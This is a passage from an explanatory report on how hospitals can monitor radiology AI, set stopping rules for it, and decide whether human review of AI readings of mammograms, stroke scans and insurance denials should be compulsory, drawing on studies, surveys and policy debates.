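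Wu proposes letting trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's assessment, and discussing cases the AI got wrong. She doesn't report any test of this. The experiment with veterinary radiologists did test having them read images before seeing the AI's results, but it measured how often they agreed with the AI, not what they learned.

Regular sessions without AI are the other obvious precaution, but the evidence on them is indirect. Detection fell in the Polish study even though nearly half of the later colonoscopies were done without AI, while in Japan it did not decline with a similar mix. Neither study had a group that always used AI, so we can't tell from either whether the breaks helped. The evidence for training before exposure to AI is also indirect, because the Norwegian study had no group that used AI from the first day.

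A hospital could reasonably adopt both precautions while it waits for better evidence, because they take little time. In the worked example, AI drafts saved 500 hours a year. Working without drafts in one session out of ten would lose about 50 of those hours and let the hospital see how its radiologists perform unaided.

### Registries and recognition schemes

The American College of Radiology runs two schemes to help hospitals monitor AI. ARCH-AI recognises departments that attest to following good practice, such as keeping an inventory of their AI tools, testing each tool locally and monitoring it afterwards. Assess-AI is a registry that collects results from many hospitals. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the College, describe how it works:

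1. The hospital sends the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and details of the scans, with patients' names removed.
2. A language model works out from each report whether the radiologist found the condition.
3. The registry calculates how often the report and the AI agreed, and compares this with other hospitals.
4. If they disagreed, local staff can open the scan, the report and the AI's result together and decide which was right.

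This is a practical way to notice a faulty update, especially since the hospital can filter results by scanner and software version. But agreement with the radiologist's report is a poor measure if she saw the AI's result first. If radiologists stop checking the AI, agreement goes up, and the registry would show an improvement. Cases that both the AI and the radiologist got wrong also never appear as disagreements. A hospital in the registry therefore still needs blind re-reading.

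Few hospitals seem to have got as far as monitoring AI in use. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined the American College of Radiology's efforts, but only four systems were fully live in its registry. In 2026 the College approved its first practice parameter, or official guidance, for imaging AI. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that a formal accreditation programme could be approved in spring 2027.

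Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to set thresholds that trigger a review and to plan how to pause a tool or return to an earlier version. They don't suggest specific numbers, and the College deliberately leaves such details to each hospital.

### A stopping rule

A hospital with 100,000 X-rays a year could adopt the rule below for AI that supports its radiologists. The limits are illustrative and based on the assumptions that blind re-reading found a serious error in 1% of reports before the hospital used AI, and that radiologists at first caught 80% of the wrong AI results in hidden tests.

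| Check | Investigate | Act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of X-rays the AI flags, weekly for each scanner | Outside the range of 19 in 20 normal weeks | More than double or less than half the usual share: switch off for that scanner |
| 200 stored X-rays, re-run after every update | Any result changes | A serious finding disappears: return to the old version |
| Blind re-reading of 300 reports a month | 7 serious errors | 10 serious errors: switch off |
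| 100 hidden tests a quarter | Fewer than 72 caught | Fewer than 68 caught: hide the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded her own |
| Serious harm after a radiologist accepted a wrong result | One case | Two with the same cause: switch off |

With five scanners, the weekly check would give about one false alarm a month, and a bad flu season could cause more, so an alarm should lead only to a quick look at the stored X-rays and recent scans. The other limits are stricter. If serious errors tripled to 3% of reports, one month's re-reading would trigger an investigation about four times in five. If radiologists' catch rate fell to 70%, three months of tests would trigger one a little over six times in ten.

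The re-reading and tests would take about 133 hours a year at two minutes per X-ray, more than a quarter of the time AI drafts saved in the worked example. A smaller hospital would need nearly as many re-readings for the same certainty, so it would do better to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same software and scanners.

One named radiologist on each shift should have the authority to switch the AI off without waiting for a committee. Before switching it back on, the hospital should find the cause of the problem, repeat its original acceptance tests, and re-read 300 new X-rays. If it finds no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. The hospital should also switch the AI off for one ordinary day each year to find out whether its radiologists can still get through the list without it.

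## Deciding whether human review should be compulsory

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's eleven public hospitals, told a business forum that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. According to Radiology Business, he said radiologists have become more expensive as demand for scans has grown, so hospitals could save a lot by letting AI do the first reading. He said AI could also give more women access to breast screening. Katz asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel whether they saw any reason not to press for a change in New York's rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer".

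Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) also credits Katz with saying that AI is "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancer. Radiology Business attributes that remark to David Lubarsky, another panelist. If Radiology Business is right, Katz's case rested on cost and access rather than accuracy.

Doctors objected within weeks. Frances Quee, president of the Doctors Council, a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, called on the hospitals' leaders to "value healers over algorithms" (Quee, 2026, *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*).

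Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for the Los Angeles County health department that Katz used to lead, answered the argument about money. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that the department has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years, but radiology staff account for less than 1% of its spending. That is under $92 million, so replacing every radiologist would cover less than 8% of the deficit.

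Brunner's figures show that AI can't rescue a public hospital system's finances, but a smaller saving may still be worth having. The figures also support compulsory review, because if radiologists cost so little, a hospital can afford to have them look at every scan, provided it can find enough of them.

Katz's point about access depends on what limits screening. A woman needs an appointment, a mammography machine and someone to operate it before there is an image to read. AI reading would let more women attend only if the limit is a shortage of readers, or if the hospital spends what it saves on extra sessions.

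Katz would still have radiologists check the scans that AI flags as abnormal, so the disagreement is about whether the law should also require a clinician to examine the scans that AI would clear.

International health bodies seem to favour compulsory human review. ICTworks quotes the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance as stating that humans "should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The World Health Professions Alliance (2026) wants regulators to ensure that licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority". The Alliance represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, according to its *Individual statement to the WHO Executive Board 158* (2026).

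But neither passage requires a clinician to look at every case. Diplomatic Courier's *WHO issues guidelines for ethical AI in health sector* quotes the WHO as suggesting that control could include choosing whether to use AI for a particular decision and varying how much discretion humans have. A hospital could reasonably claim to follow that principle if its radiologists choose which mammograms AI may clear and can stop the AI.

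### Arguments for a human on every case

People and software miss different cancers, as Lehnen and colleagues found, so a radiologist who reads what AI has cleared will find some cancers it missed, though perhaps not many. In the Spanish trial, reading the cleared mammograms would have taken a radiologist at least 62 hours for each cancer found, and longer if the AI's "normal" result had reassured her into missing some.

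Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the reporting software company Rad AI, argues in AuntMinnie that detecting an abnormality is only part of a radiologist's job, because somebody must decide what it means given the patient's symptoms, history and older scans. Christine Glastonbury, president of the American Roentgen Ray Society, also says that AI makes radiologists' judgement "more important" (AuntMinnie, *ARRS president*, 2026).

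This argument is convincing for sick patients. The same shadow on a lung may be pneumonia in someone with a fever and an old scar in someone without one, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did better when they had the patient's history. The argument is less convincing for breast screening, because the women have no symptoms and a programme can exclude those with unusual histories before the software reads any mammograms.

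A clinician may also notice a failure that nobody planned for. If the software cleared an image of the wrong body part, a radiologist would see the mistake at once. She would be much less likely to notice that scores had drifted down after a scanner update, because she sees one case at a time. Statistical monitoring would pick up the drift but might miss the single wrong image, so it doesn't fully replace case review.

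The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979, argues that someone must be accountable to the patient. CalNurses' *A.B. 1979* (2026) points out that AI holds no licence and that no regulatory board can discipline it. Seth adds that software makers disclaim responsibility for diagnosis, so if no radiologist is involved, the hospital, the doctor and the maker can each blame the others.

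WHO/Europe reports that only 8% of countries in its region have liability standards for AI in health. Ordinary negligence law still applies in the rest, but a patient might struggle to work out whom to sue over a scan that no person read. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer for now, though it would become a weaker one if legislators made the hospital or the manufacturer pay for the errors of software that works alone.

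Most patients don't seem to want the radiologist to take the blame alone. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026), an Irish survey of breast clinic patients, 73.7% said they would hold both the radiologist and the software developer responsible for an error they had made together.

A compulsory rule could also protect staff from pressure to save money. CalNurses cites a company that promoted AI agents as replacements for nurses at $9 an hour, and warns that without clear limits, employers may put labour savings ahead of safe staffing. The nurses and radiologists who say this have jobs to protect, but the remarks by Katz and Scott show that the pressure is real. A clear rule would keep finance directors from pressing heads of radiology to match a nearby hospital's lower spending on scan readers.

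A rule requiring human review can still fail, as it did at Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. If the rule requires only that a human review the decision, the employer can still spend less on the review itself.

The last argument is that a decline in one AI system's accuracy can affect far more patients than the same decline in one radiologist's. Suppose one AI system reads mammograms for a million women a year, 8,000 of whom have cancer. If an update lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 70%, it will miss 800 more cancers a year. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year and whose sensitivity falls by the same amount will miss four more.

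Scale also makes the fault easier to detect, if hospitals pool their results. With a million women screened a year, about two weeks would include enough cancers to confirm such a fall, though the interval cancers would still take up to two years to appear. A human reader limits the damage during that wait, unless she copies the software's answers. Trying each update in a few hospitals first would also limit the damage and take much less of radiologists' time.

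### What patients want

Patients clearly prefer a human to make the final decision. In the largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023 who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted the two to work together with the physician deciding, and only 4.4% wanted AI to decide alone. The hospitals surveyed whoever was willing to take part, so these patients may not be typical.

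In Singh and colleagues' survey of 1,534 people, 66.1% said they would want a radiologist to read their mammogram even if AI were more accurate.

A Texas survey found even less support for AI alone, although only about 15% of the women screened took part. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, report that 4.4% of 518 participants were comfortable with AI as the only reader. If AI found something abnormal, 88.9% of those who answered would want a radiologist to check it, and 51.3% would want AI to check a radiologist's abnormal finding.

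People can easily favour a human reader when a survey doesn't ask them to give anything up for one. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 802 Australians of screening age to choose between two hypothetical programmes at a time. The programmes differed in what the AI did, how accurate it was, who owned it and how long results took. In some, AI cleared the women at very low risk and specialists examined only the rest, which is close to what Katz proposed.

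On average, participants would accept that arrangement over two human readers with AI support only if their results came 21 days sooner. For AI reading every mammogram alone, results would have to come 39 days sooner. Australian women currently wait about 14 days for results, so no programme could shorten the wait by either amount.

The average does not show how sharply women in the sample disagreed. About 40% cared most about accuracy and showed no clear objection to AI reading mammograms alone. Another 42% strongly opposed AI reading alone. The remaining 18% disliked every use of AI and worried particularly about who owned the software and whether its makers had trained it on women like them. Preferences also vary between countries. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most women interviewed there wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any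 AI assistance, while women in a Norwegian study preferred one radiologist plus AI.

Distrust of AI could also do harm if it stops women from attending screening. Pearce and colleagues predict that, among women who had been screened before, 5.3% fewer would attend if AI replaced one of two readers than if both readers stayed and used AI. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, 530 more would stay away, including about three with cancer. The UCLA software would miss a similar number, at most four extra cancers, by clearing low-risk women. Presumably, even more women would stay away if no human read the mammogram.

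The paper's larger figure, a fall of 22%, compares introducing AI at its current accuracy with waiting until it beats every radiologist. A human still reads each mammogram in both cases, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of removing human review. What women do may also differ from what they say they would do. In the Aberdeen study, where humans read every image, only 0.5% opted out.

These preferences are a good reason to offer a human reading, but a weaker reason to require one. A programme could give every woman a human reading unless she chose a quicker result from AI alone. She would need a clear explanation before choosing, since only 21% of the Australians knew that two radiologists currently read each mammogram.

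Patients may also care more about who talks to them than about who looks at the image. In focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, participants rated their comfort with AI in radiology review at 4.0 out of 5, but their comfort with a computer-generated human telling them their diagnosis at 1.7. Requiring a radiologist to look at every scan would not help a patient who wants a person to explain the result.

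### Arguments against a compulsory rule

If AI is better than a clinician at a task, giving the clinician the final word can make decisions worse, as it did in the brain tumour study.

This objection is weaker for the cases Katz had in mind. A radiologist who re-reads a mammogram that AI has cleared can't dismiss a cancer that AI found, because it found none. At worst, she wastes time and recalls a healthy woman. She can do more harm by overruling a positive result, but few people propose skipping her review of positive results, because it also spares many healthy women further tests.

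The second objection is that waiting harms patients too, and time spent reading normal mammograms delays overdue scans. In a programme of 100,000 women with one reader each, AI that cleared 58% of them without human review would free about 2,000 hours. Radiologists could read 8,000 CT scans in that time, at 15 minutes each, but the programme might miss up to 40 more cancers.

Nobody can say in general whether that exchange is a good one. If one CT scan in 100 revealed a condition for which a few weeks' delay matters, 80 patients would benefit. But LungIMPACT showed that faster reports don't always lead to earlier treatment. A hospital that wants to drop human review on these grounds should say which queue it will shorten, and then show that patients in that queue are treated sooner.

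The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that human reviewers take the blame for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash, except that the operator's "moral crumple zone" protects the technology rather than the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and left the aircraft to pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

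If a radiologist has ten seconds to check each scan that AI has cleared and she misses a cancer, the patient's lawyer will find her signature on the report, but not the name of the manager who set the pace. She may also be losing the skill she needs to catch the AI's mistakes. Gitau (2026) makes this point in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* about doctors who identify cancerous cells in bone marrow. Hospitals want AI because these specialists are scarce, but specialists who leave the routine slides to AI may become less able to tell when it is wrong.

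More time would often solve the problem, and in those cases Elish's argument is a reason to improve review rather than abandon it. It is a stronger argument against compulsory review when nobody could do the job well. For example, cancer is so rare among low-risk mammograms that giving radiologists longer to read each one won't make it much easier for them to stay alert.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give officials an excuse to adopt poor software, since a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before they adopt it.

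Green objects to assuming that human review works. Regulators partly address this by reviewing many medical devices before sale rather than relying on the clinician alone. But companies have tested few of the authorised radiology devices with a human in the loop, so for most of the others, the clinician's check is only assumed to work.

### The hospitals' case against AB 1979

California's hospitals objected to an early version of AB 1979 for more practical reasons. In *CHA Position*, Farouk (2026) wrote to legislators on behalf of nearly 400 hospitals and health systems in May, when the bill still required hospitals to ensure that clinicians exercised independent judgement.

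Mark Farouk argued that the bill defined clinical decisions so broadly that it would cover drug suggestions, warnings that a patient is getting worse, and AI-drafted discharge summaries. He also saw a conflict with a state requirement to share patient records, because hospitals use decision support to sort those records and would have to prove that clinicians weren't relying on it alone. He objected most to making the hospital legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do.

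That complaint is partly right. A hospital can't make a radiologist think, but it decides how many scans are on her list, whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, and what happens to her if she disagrees. Elish worries that clinicians will be blamed for conditions only their employer can change, while Farouk worries that employers will be blamed for what only a clinician can do. Dividing responsibility would address both worries. The hospital would answer for the time, information and authority it gives the reviewer, and the reviewer would answer for how she uses them.

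Legislators moved the final law in that direction by changing the duty to "reasonable steps". The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists the association's position on the amended bill as neutral.

### Three possible rules

A legislator who wants to settle the dispute could choose between three rules:

- **Universal review:** a clinician examines every case before the AI's result takes effect.
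- **Review by default:** a clinician examines every case unless prospective evidence for that particular task shows that AI alone is no worse.
- **Sampled supervision:** AI may act alone, while clinicians monitor its results, re-read a sample and can switch it off.

| | Universal review | Review by default | Sampled supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening mammogram | A radiologist reads it | A radiologist reads it until a large trial supports AI alone | AI clears it now |
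| Suspected stroke | A radiologist reads every scan, perhaps before any alert | A radiologist reads every scan, but the alert goes out at once | The alert goes out at once, and AI may clear scans |
| Insurance denial | A doctor reviews each one | A doctor reviews each one until the insurer proves the software as good | Software denies, and doctors check a sample |

Under review by default, whether a person must read a normal mammogram depends on what "no worse" means. The Spanish strategy meets that standard for the number of cancers found but not for the number of recalls, and its published results don't include interval cancers.

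A trial could settle the question of interval cancers, but it would have to be very large. Suppose the test is the one MASAI used, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. If AI alone were exactly as good as double reading, the number of interval cancers needed in each group would be about

> 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 1.2)² ≈ 472

At the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that means nearly 270,000 women in each group, or nearly 540,000 in total. MASAI passed with a fifth as many because its AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers than the other group. Britain's EDITH trial, with a target of 660,000 women, shows that a trial of this size is possible. The result would apply only to the software tested, so a regulator would also have to decide how much a product may change before its maker needs new evidence.

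Review by default is the better rule for mammograms at present, at least where a programme can find enough readers. Reviewing only a sample would bring the savings years earlier, but it is a poor safeguard because a sample of cleared mammograms would seldom contain a missed cancer. Even a perfect trial wouldn't persuade someone who believes that every woman is entitled to have a person look at her scan. That disagreement is about values, and two-thirds of the Irish patients sided with the radiologist.

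A suspected stroke involves several decisions, and the rules differ on only some of them. Under every rule, doctors will decide on treatment, because removing a clot from the brain is a dangerous procedure that a specialist has to perform.

They differ over the alert. If universal review covers alerts as well as diagnoses, and a radiologist takes ten minutes to open the scan, the stroke team learns of the clot ten minutes later. The patient can lose brain tissue during that delay, whereas a false alert takes up only a few minutes of the team's time. A sensible version of universal review would therefore exempt alerts.

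The rules also differ over scans in which the software finds nothing. Suppose it would clear 900 scans, ten of which show a blocked artery. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 75 hours. A radiologist who finds eight of the ten spends a little over nine hours per patient helped, compared with at least 62 hours for each cancer among the cleared mammograms. Re-reading one scan in ten would find only one of the ten blockages on average, and probably too late to treat it. Sampling protects future patients from a faulty system, but when an error does its harm within hours, somebody has to read every scan because sampling doesn't help the patients the system has already missed.

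An insurance denial is different because the insurer can sometimes undo it. Cigna's PxDx denials came after patients had already had their tests, so the harm was financial. Suppose a proper review costs $300. Reviewing 300,000 denials would cost $90 million, but reviewing a random sample of 300 would cost $90,000. If 10% of the denials were wrong, the sample would reveal about 30 mistakes, enough to show that the system was faulty. A regulator could then make the insurer reopen every similar claim and repay the patients, including those who never appealed. For small bills, this would protect patients better than having a doctor hastily sign each denial.

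When an insurer refuses to approve care in advance, a doctor should review the refusal before it takes effect, because a patient who goes without an operation for six months can't get those months back. Some people would insist on this even for a $350 blood test, because they think insurers owe patients a decision by a person whenever they deny care. Evidence about accuracy can't settle whether they're right, but the money insurers spend reviewing small denials eventually comes from premiums.

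If a regulator relies on samples, someone other than the insurer should choose and check them, because an insurer that profits from wrong denials has little reason to look for them.
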